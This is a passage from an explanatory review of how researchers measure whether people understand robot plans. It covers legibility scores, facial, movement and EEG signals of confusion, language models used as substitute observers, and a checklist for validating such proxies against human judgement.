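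Before they saw any moves, participants already thought the destination that was easier to reach was more likely, whereas most simulated observers start with equal probabilities. A simple formula produced probabilities that had a correlation of 0.91 with these initial opinions across 20 puzzles. It gives each destination a difficulty of 5 plus the number of steps in its shortest solution, up to a limit, and makes its probability inversely proportional to that difficulty. With solutions of 5 and 15 steps, the difficulties are 10 and 20, so the easier destination starts with a probability of 20/30, or 0.67.

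Such a starting preference can change a legibility score considerably. In the earlier example with ratios of 1 and 0.667, the true goal had a probability of 0.58 at a temperature of 1. If people initially considered the other goal twice as likely, that probability would fall to 0.41, and they would tend to guess wrong.

Pauses also affected people's guesses. Participants' average confidence that the player was pursuing the easy goal was 0.86 when the player moved quickly, but 0.75 after a long pause. A score based only on the order and cost of actions cannot reflect this difference, although timing information did not improve the models' overall fit in this experiment.

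A small pilot study in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) suggests that a simulated observer's match with people's guesses can depend heavily on how it assumes the agent plans. Eight people repeatedly guessed an agent's goal as they watched ten sequences of moves, most of them inefficient or unsuccessful. A simulated observer that allows for limited planning correlated at 0.89 with their average guesses, compared with 0.51 for an alternative. In one sequence, the alternative still rated a yellow gem as by far the most likely goal after the agent had turned back from it. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the ten scores, because they compare the probabilities of goals, while Wallkotter and colleagues compared the order of clips.

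### More recent scores and tests

Since then, researchers have mostly gone back to testing one method against a few alternatives, which shows whether the method helps but doesn't update the benchmark's correlations. *Legibot* (2024) found that people read paths from its planner for service robots significantly better than paths from an ordinary planner, but concluded that its planner's paths were still not highly legible.

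*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) defines a simpler score for robots that infer a user's goal. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, which divides the probability of the robot's action if a user were pursuing the inferred goal by its probability under the most easily confused alternative. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a ratio of 3 and a score of about 1.1. A negative score means that the action fits the alternative better. Because the score uses only one alternative, adding goals that the action fits poorly doesn't change it. In Persiani and Hellström's method, adding such goals would lower the probability of the true goal.

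*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method for making robot movements more or less legible on demand, but tests it only in simulation and leaves human participants to future work. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) mentions the alternative of training an observer model to predict the goals that people infer. This approach uses human judgements collected in advance instead of some assumptions about how people reason.

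The study by Goyal and colleagues shows that a legibility score can also be calculated for the wrong goal. They had 45 people walk up and down a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way under five different control programs. One program made the robot's destination as clear as possible, which was easy because the robot could only be heading for one end of the hallway or the other. But participants rated this program no more competent than one with no legibility score, and were no more likely to agree that they could quickly tell where the robot was heading.

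People needed to know which side the robot would pass on. Two programs that signalled a side and adapted it to the person's movements got the highest competence ratings. They also did a larger share of the collision avoidance, so clearer signals may not be the only reason for the ratings. A third program chose a side at random and kept to it. It was rated no more competent than the program without a legibility score, but people settled on a safe way past the robot about a second earlier.

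A second group of 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three programs, although their movements still showed some benefit from the clearer signals. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether a higher temperature describes distracted people better, and leave the effect of different temperatures to future work.

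## Inferring understanding from reactions, movement and brain signals

In Goyal and colleagues' hallway study, distracted walkers gave the robots similar ratings but moved differently around them. Researchers can record such movements, film faces, log every push on a joystick, or use scalp electrodes to detect error-related potentials, all without interrupting people to ask questions. Error-related potentials are small voltage changes that follow an event someone sees as wrong.

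An observer's reaction to a plan comes too late to help the robot choose that plan, but the robot could still use it as a warning that the observer is confused, or it could be used as an example to train a later score. Both uses require inferring understanding from the signal, and every signal has other possible causes.

| Measure | What researchers record | Inference about understanding | Another possible cause |
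|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | where the person looks and for how long | a long look at the robot means confusion | the person is ready for the next joint step |
| Facial expression | movements of the facial muscles | a frown means that the action made no sense | the person dislikes the action |
| Hesitation | pauses, freezing, slow responses | the person can't tell what the robot will do | the person is busy with a phone |
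| Corrective commands | when and how far the person overrides the robot | the plan made no sense to the person | the person understands the plan and disagrees with it |
| Walking path | turns and changes of speed | smooth walking means that the robot's path was clear | the robot kept out of the way |
| Control effort | how hard the person pushes the joystick | letting go means that the person can see where the robot is heading | the person has given up steering |
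| Error-related potentials | voltage at the scalp after an event | the action went against the person's expectations | the event was visually striking or unpleasant |

### Faces at a coffee machine

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and let passers-by order from it. They recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. The robot made 43 errors, some planned and some not. In one case it dropped a coffee capsule, carried on as if nothing had happened and brewed a cup of hot water. People reacted to all but one of the errors, but they also reacted when nothing had gone wrong:

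| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. An interaction lasted more than five minutes on average, while the first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds, so a smile had much more time to occur outside errors. Still, a smile alone is weak evidence for a robot that something has gone wrong. Freezing is much better evidence, but people froze at only one error in seven.

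Helping a robot is a poor sign of confusion about its plan. Someone who puts a cup under the machine because the robot forgot to has probably understood what the robot was trying to do. The correction shows that the person thought the robot's action was wrong, but it also suggests that they interpreted its plan correctly.

Success can also provoke a reaction. Some people who had seen the robot fail to pick up a capsule leaned in and smiled when it managed the same step on a later visit. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had already found this problem when they trained software to detect errors from facial movements. Their 23 participants believed they had taught a robot arm to unpack boxes, and the arm then dropped one. All of them later said they had noticed the error, but two showed no visible reaction and two others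 reacted to almost everything the robot did. The researchers left these four out of the training data. For the other 19, the software missed no errors but gave 0.61 false alarms per trial, caused by reactions to other things the robot did, such as putting an object in the right place. With five new people and a different task, it missed four of 15 errors.

The expressions also don't have fixed meanings. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. Participants frowned an average of 0.53 times during a demonstration with a mistake and 0.21 times during a correct one. But they also smiled and nodded about twice as often when the robot got the dance wrong. One participant frowned, sighed, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot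 that it had danced correctly.

People may not show their confusion. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 40 people talking to a robot about recipes. The robot sometimes deliberately interrupted them, gave too little information or made irrelevant remarks. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. Software that analysed their faces detected mistakes barely better than chance, although it could recognise confusion in short clips of people with very expressive faces. Human raters caught only about half of the deliberate mistakes. Conversation is a different setting from watching a robot carry out a plan, but the study suggests that a calm face is weak evidence of understanding.

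Gaze has even more possible meanings. *Gaze Detection and Analysis for Initiating Joint Activity in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) found that people on an assembly task tended to look at the robot when they were ready to work with it, but also when it made an error or was slow. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), looking at a robot during a chat was associated with finding it uncanny, whereas looking at it during a joint game predicted poor performance. The same long look could therefore come from a worker who understands the plan and is waiting for a part, or from one who is lost.

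### Walking past a robot and steering one

Goyal and colleagues tracked markers on each walker's helmet and calculated two measures of movement. Average acceleration rises when someone keeps speeding up and slowing down. Path irregularity is the amount of unnecessary turning per metre walked. The researchers treated both as signs of how much trouble the robot caused, and used them alongside the questionnaires.

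| Robot's program, compared with one that sent no deliberate signal | Walkers' acceleration | Competence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a passing side and adapts to the walker | lower | higher |
| Signals a side chosen at random | lower | no clear difference |
| Signals which end of the hallway it is heading for | no improvement | no clear difference |
| Signals a side and adapts, with a distracted walker | lower for one of two programs | no clear difference |

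Walkers' behaviour matched their reports on the adaptive programs when they were paying attention, and neither measure showed a benefit from signalling the destination. But walkers moved more smoothly without giving better ratings when the robot chose a side at random, and also when they were distracted.

Path irregularity did not differ significantly between the programs, so two measurements of the same walk can lead to different conclusions. More importantly, the lower acceleration came with no reported gain in understanding. The question closest to understanding asked whether people could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, and their agreement did not differ significantly between the programs. The question's wording may be part of the reason, since everyone could see that the robot was heading for the other end.

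A walker can also fully understand a robot and still have to dodge it. Participants complained that the robots without a passing signal got in their way. Habit could explain some of the coordination too, because in 69% of encounters the walker and robot passed each other on the customary side. The random program provides some evidence against this explanation, because it followed the custom only about half the time and people still accelerated less around it than around the robot with no signal.

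Distraction looks much like hesitation. People who were listening to a recording and answering questions walked at 0.96 metres per second on average, compared with 1.11 for the undistracted group. A robot that interpreted slow walking as uncertainty about its intentions would have mistaken the effect of distraction for a response to its own behaviour.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* provides a closer link between behaviour and understanding. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction. Software inferred which object they wanted and helped them steer. It did so with no special effort to be legible, or with a medium or high weight on movements that would reveal its inference. Halfway through each trial, the researchers paused the task and asked two questions:

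| Weight on legibility | Trials in which people said that the robot understood their intention | Trials in which people correctly named the object it had inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% |
| Medium | 96% | 96% |
| High | 99% | 99% |

Control effort, the average strength of a person's push on the stick, followed a similar pattern. It fell significantly when the software gave legibility a medium weight, but did not differ significantly between medium and high weights. This fits the idea that people stop steering once they can see that the robot has understood them.

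The match is encouraging, but it is based only on averages for three conditions. The researchers do not report whether a person pushed less in the particular trials where they recognised the robot's inference. Correct answers to the questions also do not necessarily show that people were reading the robot's movements, because people who assumed that the software had understood them would name the object they wanted and be right whenever the software was. Trials in which the software was confident but wrong would have shown which people were doing, but the researchers did not directly test such cases.

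People may also have put in less effort because resisting the robot seemed pointless, rather than because it was clearly going to the right object. The software took over completely when a person let go of the stick, and some participants found the most legible version too assertive. The rules for sharing control were the same in every condition, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

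The researchers then had 15 people steer a real robot arm. They asked no questions halfway through, because stopping the arm would have disrupted the interaction and created a safety risk. With legible assistance, effort averaged over time fell by 27%, but trials took 12% longer, so total effort fell by only about 18%. In ratings given after each trial, people also found the robot more intuitive with this assistance. A behavioural substitute for questions would be useful in this setting but hard to check, since the researchers had no answers about the inferred goal to compare with the effort.

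### A helmet that registers surprise

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, proposed measuring people's brain responses to a robot's plan instead of their outward behaviour. They imagined factory workers wearing safety helmets fitted with electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage at the scalp. The robot would use a quick response linked to surprise to detect that a particular action had seemed wrong, and slower measures, such as stress, to help it learn its co-workers' preferences. All four researchers had also worked on explicability. A dependable signal of this kind could replace the labels that the original explicability score has to predict.

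The researchers' actual tests were much more modest. In one demonstration, the system recognised a person's blink in the EEG signal and stopped the robot's arm. The blink served as a command, so this shows that a person can control a robot through the headset, but not that the headset can detect confusion. In another demonstration, the robot spelled words with lettered blocks and sometimes chose a wrong letter. The researchers hoped to detect surprise at the mistake but had "mixed results". They planned to change headsets because theirs had no electrodes over the central area of the brain, where the response is strongest.

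Chakraborti and colleagues also used stress readings to teach a robot which block to leave alone. A person wanted one of six blocks, and the robot was supposed to notice their frustration when it took that block for its tower. The learning process still had unresolved problems. Even without them, it would have measured preference rather than understanding, because the person knows exactly what the robot is doing and objects to it. The researchers described early trials with fellow students as promising and said a systematic evaluation was still to come, but they reported no accuracy for detecting reactions to a plan.

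Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, measured how accurately software could tell, from the EEG recording of a single viewing, whether a person had watched a robot succeed or fail. In hundreds of short videos, five people saw an arm pour orange juice into a cup or spill it, and 11 saw robots pick up a ball or fail to. The software's average accuracy was at best 62% for the juice and 53% for the ball, where guessing would give 50%.

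Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2018), in *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals*, used a neural network to raise the accuracy for the ball videos to about 64%, with 12 people and apparently the same set of recordings. The same kind of network could tell which of the two robots was in the video 78% of the time, so the signals were a better guide to what the robot looked like than to whether it had succeeded. This makes it harder to know what the software is picking up when it detects an error, since spilled juice also looks different from juice in a cup. Welke and colleagues note that the software may be picking up this visual difference, and that a spill may provoke a stronger emotional response than a missed ball.

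### A spilled drink and a broken light bulb

Seeing a robot fail is quite different from failing to understand its plan. A person who sees a robot spill juice across a table usually knows what it was trying to do, and so can tell that it failed. When a robot darkens a room by breaking the bulbs, every step succeeds, but the observer is puzzled because they see no reason for the method. Both experiences might still produce a similar brain response if they go against an expectation, but that needs testing.

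Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, tested something closer to a puzzling plan. A simulated robot announced that it would choose a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer, then pointed either to that tool or to a different one. The pointing was wrong only because it contradicted the robot's stated intention, so the movement's appearance is a less likely explanation for the brain response. Across nine people, the average of the detection rates for correct and incorrect pointing was 91%, with individual results from 80% to 97%.

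Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to plans. Participants were asked to judge whether the robot's words matched its gesture, so the researchers had in effect asked them a question and read the answer from the EEG. A worker who is thinking about something else may not make that comparison. The announcement also gave everyone the same expectation, whereas people watching a robot carry out an ordinary plan have to form their own.

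Timing is also a difficulty, because error-related potentials are easiest to find when the researcher knows exactly when something went wrong. Kim and colleagues had to search a window of several seconds, because some people seemed to judge the robot from the direction of its arm and others waited for the final gesture. A plan can become puzzling even more gradually. When the rover in Zhang and colleagues' example drove away from the storage area and then back, one observer might have started to wonder at the first move and another only at the second.

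The coffee robot gave some natural examples of the missing case. It gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and took two at a time so that a full cup would not be too hot to hold. Some customers thought these were errors. Detecting a reaction to the second cup would be a false alarm for software designed to find robot failures, but a success for a measure of understanding. Stiber and colleagues give no separate figures for reactions to these actions, so it is unknown whether people who thought something had gone wrong could have been told apart by their faces from people who wondered why the robot was doing it.

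### When most actions make sense

Suppose someone did build a detector that raised an alarm for 80% of the actions that puzzle the observer (its sensitivity) and stayed silent for 80% of those that don't (its specificity). If 10% of the robot's actions were puzzling, then out of 1,000 actions the detector would raise an alarm for 80 of the 100 puzzling ones and 180 of the 900 others. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31%, would be right.

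Laboratory studies can hide this problem because they contain so many errors. About half of Welke and colleagues' videos showed a failure, and a third of the gestures in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong. The table shows the share of alarms that would be right for detectors with equal sensitivity and specificity:

| Sensitivity and specificity | If half of all actions are puzzling | If 10% are puzzling |
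|---|---|---|
| 64%, as with the ball videos | 64% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 91%, as with the pointing robot | 91% | 53% |

The facial detector has the same weakness. Each trial lasted roughly a minute and included one error, so about six in ten alarms were correct. If the robot made an error only once every ten minutes and people reacted to its other actions at the same rate, there would be about five false alarms for every correct one.

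A robot could wait for more evidence before it responds. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. Suppose the robot in the first example had two observers who were puzzled by the same actions, and it responded only when both alarms went off. It would catch 64 puzzling actions and have 36 false alarms, so 64% of its responses would be right. This assumes that errors in the two alarms are independent, but in practice people laugh because their friends are laughing. A robot with only one observer can't use this method.

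How much false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds. Slowing down for a second does little harm, but stopping to explain every third or fourth action to someone who already understood it would soon become annoying. The absence of an alarm from the 80% detector is more informative. Only 20 of the 740 actions without an alarm would be puzzling, partly because puzzling actions were rare to begin with.

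### From a reaction to an interpretation

These signals are best suited to measuring the simplest of the four senses of understanding, which is whether the observer finds the plan unsurprising. A sudden change in an observer's face or brain activity can be evidence that an action surprised them, if researchers have ruled out dislike and outside distractions. The lack of a reaction is weaker evidence that they expected the action, since they may be hiding their surprise or looking at a phone.

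Movement can also be good evidence that someone can act on a robot's plan. A walker who settles early on one side and passes the robot smoothly has coordinated with it, whatever they say afterwards. Researchers still need to check how much the robot contributed to that coordination.

None of the signals shows by itself that a person has an interpretation, let alone that it is correct. A frown does not show what the person thinks the robot is doing. Behaviour can narrow this down when different interpretations lead to different actions, as when someone corrects a robot towards one object instead of another. Speech can reveal more. Customers of the coffee robot who were in groups volunteered information about 96% of its errors, often by discussing the cause, while people on their own did so for 15%. But people happened to voice these interpretations without a prompt, and researchers had to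 listen and judge what they meant.

Calibration can still require asking people questions, because software needs labelled examples before it can connect a signal to a state of mind. The labels determine what it learns to detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) used EEG recordings from 12 people, labelled according to whether the robot had made an error. This avoids asking anyone, but it trains the software to recognise robot errors, including any that the observer understood completely. The button presses in Janssens and colleagues' study are better suited to measuring understanding because they record what each person thought at the time.

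People also differ enough that one round of answers may not be enough. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained a separate EEG decoder for each of 12 people, and Kim and colleagues trained theirs on seven sets of 54 labelled episodes from each participant. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success within individuals but doesn't test the models on anyone new. For puzzling plans, someone would have to get the labels by asking people about actions like taking the second cup, because the robot's own record of failures can't supply them. They would also have to find out whether people who knew the reason for an action reacted differently from those who didn't.

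## Using a language model in place of the observer

A large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, can assess a plan before the robot acts, when there are no frowns or swerves to observe. A designer, or the robot's own software, follows these steps:

1. Describe the robot, its abilities and its goal, in words or images.
2. State what the observer knows and can see.
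3. List the actions in the plan.
4. Ask how the observer would judge the plan, for example whether they would expect it.
5. Turn the answer into a number, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The robot can repeat this for every candidate plan and carry out the one with the highest score. Nobody has to label actions, and the method doesn't have to assume that people expect efficient movement, unlike programs that infer a goal from how efficiently a plan reaches it. The human judgement comes from the model's training text, most of it written by people who never saw the robot.

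The second step still requires a model of the observer. Suppose the description mentions that the robot has trouble moving, and its plan is to break the light bulbs. The language model then has information that the householder lacks, and it has to answer without using that information. Someone also has to decide what the householder knows and describe it in the prompt, the text given to the language model. That description can be as wrong as any other model of the observer.

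### Twenty situations in 2024

In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested the idea on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Kambhampati also worked on the original explicability score.

The researchers wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour. The settings were a robot called Fetch that carries blocks, a rover crossing a grid, a grid with obstacles that a designer can arrange, a search-and-rescue team, and a shipping port. The behaviours were explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (keeping several possible goals open). Each prompt defined one behaviour and asked whether the plan, or the layout in the designer's grid, fitted the definition.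 A second question offered three reasons for the answer.

One hundred people answered the same questions online, 20 for each setting. GPT-4's answers to these plain prompts resembled theirs. People also tended to agree with its explanations, and average ratings ranged from 3.47 out of 5 for explicability to 4.23 for legibility. The explanation with the lowest rating, 2.4, was for one of Fetch's plans. GPT-4 called the plan inexplicable, as the researchers intended, but gave the false reason that the block was already in the right place.

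Verma and colleagues then altered the prompts. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", lowered GPT-4's accuracy for all four behaviours. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the observer could not see the robot and added "can't say" to the possible answers. They considered "can't say" the only correct answer, but GPT-4 gave it in just one of the 20 situations.

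They also gave GPT-4 the same prompts ten times and found that it switched between yes and no. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because they ran the main version of the test with the model's temperature setting, which controls how random its answers are, at the maximum.

To test how such alterations affect people's judgments, the researchers filmed a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping left, towards one of two possible destinations. Of 20 new participants, 90% called the robot's behavior legible, and 85% still did when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say" and 25% chose "no". They also gave frames from the blurred video, at four sampling rates, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In three of the four runs, it answered that it could not see the robot clearly but the plan was legible.

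### Who decides what is explicable

Verma and colleagues set the right answers themselves. That is reasonable for legibility, because anyone can work out which goals a plan leaves open. But explicability depends on whether observers find the plan expected, so it is odd to mark their answers wrong. The table shows how often people gave the intended answer to the yes-or-no question (or its equivalent for the designer's grid):

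| Behaviour | Average over the five settings | Lowest and highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 44% | 30% and 60% |
| Legible | 80% | 65% and 90% |
| Predictable | 83% | 75% and 90% |
| Obfuscatory | 75% | 55% and 90% |

Most participants disagreed with the researchers about explicability in three of the five settings. For example, Fetch has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. The researchers expected observers to find this unnecessary, but 70% of participants said they would find the plan explicable. A language model that gave the researchers' expected answer would have been wrong about what most of these participants thought. The paper emphasises that people were at least 69% accurate in every setting, but this figure averages the four behaviours, which hides the disagreement about explicability.

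People may have leaned towards saying yes. That would produce much the same pattern, because in most of the situations the intended answer was "no" for explicability and "yes" for the other behaviours.

The prompts also included much of what an observer would normally have to work out. Participants first read that a plan is inexplicable if some of its actions seem unnecessary, so they were applying a definition as well as reporting a reaction. In the rover's explicability prompt, they read which route they were supposed to expect, but also about barriers they were supposed not to know about. Someone who has just read about the barriers can easily see the reason for a detour. A language model that receives the expected route in its prompt doesn't have to work out what people expect, which was the hard part of building the earlier scores.

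Another weakness in the evidence that GPT-4 resembled people is that the researchers' test didn't match the answers up by situation. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and found a distance of 0.04 between GPT-4's answers and people's, compared with 0.3 between GPT-4's answers and the intended ones. But suppose people say yes to the first ten situations and no to the other ten, while a model does the reverse. Both say yes half the time, so the distance is zero, although they disagree about every situation. A robot needs to know which plans will puzzle people in order to choose between them, so predicting the overall share of puzzling plans isn't enough.

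GPT-4's one correct answer in 20 is not directly comparable with the 75% of 20 people who chose "can't say", because the first figure covers 20 written situations and the second covers 20 people watching one filmed situation. No people answered the altered written prompts, which are themselves confusing. For example, the altered legibility prompt for Fetch says that the observer cannot see the robot, then addresses the reader as the observer and describes what the robot did.

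"No" was also a defensible answer. The prompt defines a plan as legible if the observer can identify the goal, and an observer who can't see the robot can't do that. The quarter of participants who chose "no" may have reasoned this way. GPT-4's "yes" to the blurred video has no similar justification, so it was a real failure, though in only one situation.

### Whether newer models still fail

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 20 situations with a newer model, so how a current model would score is unknown. Later studies do provide evidence about the individual weaknesses.

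Models are probably much less sensitive to wording now. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models that work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude. They wrote new tasks based on the alterations that GPT-3 had failed on in 2023, which had also inspired Verma and colleagues. The reasoning models did consistently better on altered tasks. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new form of reasoning about minds. The difference matters little for a score if the answers are right, but none of these tasks involved watching a robot.

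*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, concludes that language models match people on static theory-of-mind tests, but that the link between the beliefs the models represent and the actions they plan is brittle and often needs prompting. A robot whose planner runs on a language model may therefore fail to take the observer into account unless the process includes a separate, explicit question about the observer.

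*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeated three earlier human studies, using language models as the participants. When GPT-4 read descriptions of robots' behaviour, its surprise ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's. The average correlation across surprise, desirability and intention was 0.83, and 0.81 after the researchers reworded the descriptions in case the model had memorised them. Results with video have improved less clearly.

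Another study was about what a robot should say after an error or other event. The correlation was 0.82 when GPT-4 read a description and 0.57 when it received video frames and the dialogue. GPT-4 described only half of the videos correctly. When the robot took an inefficient path, GPT-4 noted that the robot had succeeded but left out the inefficiency, which a measure of explicability needs to detect.

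*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, used GPT-5 instead of a human to judge success. On 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, its verdict matched the human one 78 times, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. This agreement is useful, but GPT-4 could often recognise success already. *RoboWorM* (2026), which compared automated judges with human raters of generated robot videos, found that current models still struggle with fine spatial and temporal detail.

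### Ratings from the people a robot guided

*Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to measuring understanding. In a university tunnel and a corridor, 69 passers-by followed a robot to a mark on the floor. The robot sometimes went straight there and sometimes spun on the spot or headed the wrong way. It stopped now and then so that people could rate how competent and surprising it had been, and how clear its intentions were.

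The researchers turned the ratings into high or low and left out the neutral ones. They then gave language models the positions of the robot and the people around it over the eight seconds before each rating, as lists of coordinates, and asked for one rating at a time. The prompt also contained examples with people's actual ratings. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, on a test set where guessing would be right half the time:

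| Examples in the prompt | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from other people | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| 4 from the same person | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 from others and 4 from the same person | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| 68 from other people | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| 64 from others and 4 from the same person | 79% | 76% | 75% |

Four of an observer's own ratings helped the model about as much as 68 from strangers, which suggests that much of what the model lacked was specific to the individual. The most accurate version therefore requires asking each person several questions first.

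Two other things limit what we can learn about plans from these figures. The model was given the movements of the follower and other pedestrians, and it was less accurate without them. Part of its accuracy therefore came from people's reactions, which a robot doesn't have while it is still choosing a plan. Also, "clear intentions" was the follower's own impression, and nobody checked whether followers correctly understood what the robot was doing when it turned away from the mark.

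Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues chose fast models without extended reasoning because a robot needs quick answers, so their percentages are not the best that language models can achieve. However, more reasoning may not help much. In their study, asking for a step-by-step explanation sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and Wachowiak and colleagues found that doing so made GPT-4's ratings less like people's.

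A language model's answers can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), five language models read conversations between a robot and 25 older adults, then rated how each person had felt. Each model gave nearly the same ratings every time. The models' enjoyment ratings correlated positively with people's own (0.46 to 0.72). But for comfort, which the researchers derived from a question about how strange the conversation felt, the correlations were negative (−0.44 to −0.67).

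A reversal this uniform could come from scoring the question in the wrong direction. In another test, with invented conversations, the models' strangeness ratings fell as the conversation became friendlier. Lockwood and colleagues count this as the same failure, but the ratings should fall if a high rating means "strange". Their live test avoids this ambiguity, though it had only four participants. The participants rated the strangeness of talking to the robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model's average was 1.25.

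### One answer for many observers

A language model trained on the writing of millions of people might well predict how people react on average. Individual reactions are harder to predict, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *InterSocialBench*. They asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 written situations, for example whether it should comfort someone who is upset or stay quietly nearby. They also gave the situations to seven language models, each under 16 personality descriptions, and treated the answers as votes.

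The winning answer from GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, matched a person's first choice 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. People disagreed so much that a method giving everyone the same answer could match at most 49% of first choices, which is the rate for the most popular human answer to each situation. People also changed their own answers. When a situation came up twice in the questionnaire, only 43 of 99 people made the same first choice both times.

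The personality descriptions did not reproduce this disagreement. With equal numbers of responses, people made 4.68 different choices per situation on average, while the models made between 2.06 and 3.46. These choices were preferences about what a robot should do, so they don't measure understanding. But a single score for comprehensibility would also hide disagreement, as it did in the study of drivers.

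Good agreement with average ratings would still be useful. A warehouse robot could use the language model to reject plans that would puzzle a typical newcomer, provided researchers had tested the model on similar plans and similar people. The scores would be safer for ranking plans than for deciding whether one is clear enough, because Wachowiak and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings could follow the same order as people's ratings and still be too favourable.

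The same agreement wouldn't justify conclusions about a particular worker. She may have seen the robot take the same detour every morning, or have had her back turned when it picked up the box. She may also judge robots by different standards than she judges people. GPT-4 tended to give an action the same rating whether a robot or a person performed it, and its correlation with the differences in people's surprise was only 0.03.

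If the robot has information about what the worker knows and can see, a designer can put it in the prompt, but then has to check that the language model's answers change as people's do. The designer could keep the plan the same, tell only half of the participants about a blocked corridor, and see whether the model predicts the difference between the two groups. Verma and colleagues tried something similar when they stated that the observer couldn't see the robot, but they had no matching group of people for the written prompts.

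## How to test a proxy before it replaces human judgement

Any score needs checking against people before it can stand in for them, whether it comes from a language model, task labels, distances between plans, goal probabilities or brain signals. A full check has seven steps:

1. Name the sense of understanding that the score is supposed to stand for.
2. Choose a criterion that played no part in building the score.
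3. Collect plans without using the score to select them.
4. Keep some plans and some people out of the calibration, and test the score on those.
5. Compare the score with simple alternatives, such as the length of the plan.
6. Repeat the test in a new setting and with a new kind of observer.
7. Let a planner search for the plans with the highest scores, and test people on those plans.

A score can fail at any point, so the steps that take the least effort come first. A score that predicts people's answers no better than plan length does is not worth testing in a warehouse.

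### Choosing the question

Surprise ratings suit the question of whether observers find a plan unsurprising. For the other three senses of understanding, a researcher can set people a task:

| Task | What success suggests | Why the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the goal partway through | the person has the right purpose in mind | with two possible goals, half of all blind guesses are right |
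| Predict the next step | the person can anticipate the robot | the person may know a pattern but not the reason for it |
| Spot a fault | the person knows what the robot should be doing | some people report anything that looks odd |
| Describe the plan freely | the person has an interpretation | some people understand more than they can put into words |

The task used to test a proxy should differ from the one used to develop it. If a proxy was trained on drivers' labels of which actions were "explicable", testing it against more of those labels can show only that it predicts them.

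The same person can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI program would classify curves. A coloured overlay marked the part of each curve that the program had supposedly relied on. In the group whose overlays were completely correct, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 could name the feature that mattered, a local peak or trough. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern.

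Some of the 11 may simply have struggled to describe an abstract shape. Others may have learned to use the overlay without understanding the rule. Someone working near a robot could learn that it always turns left at a certain shelf without knowing why. They could then keep out of its way, but they couldn't tell when it should have turned right instead.

### Being right and finding it easy

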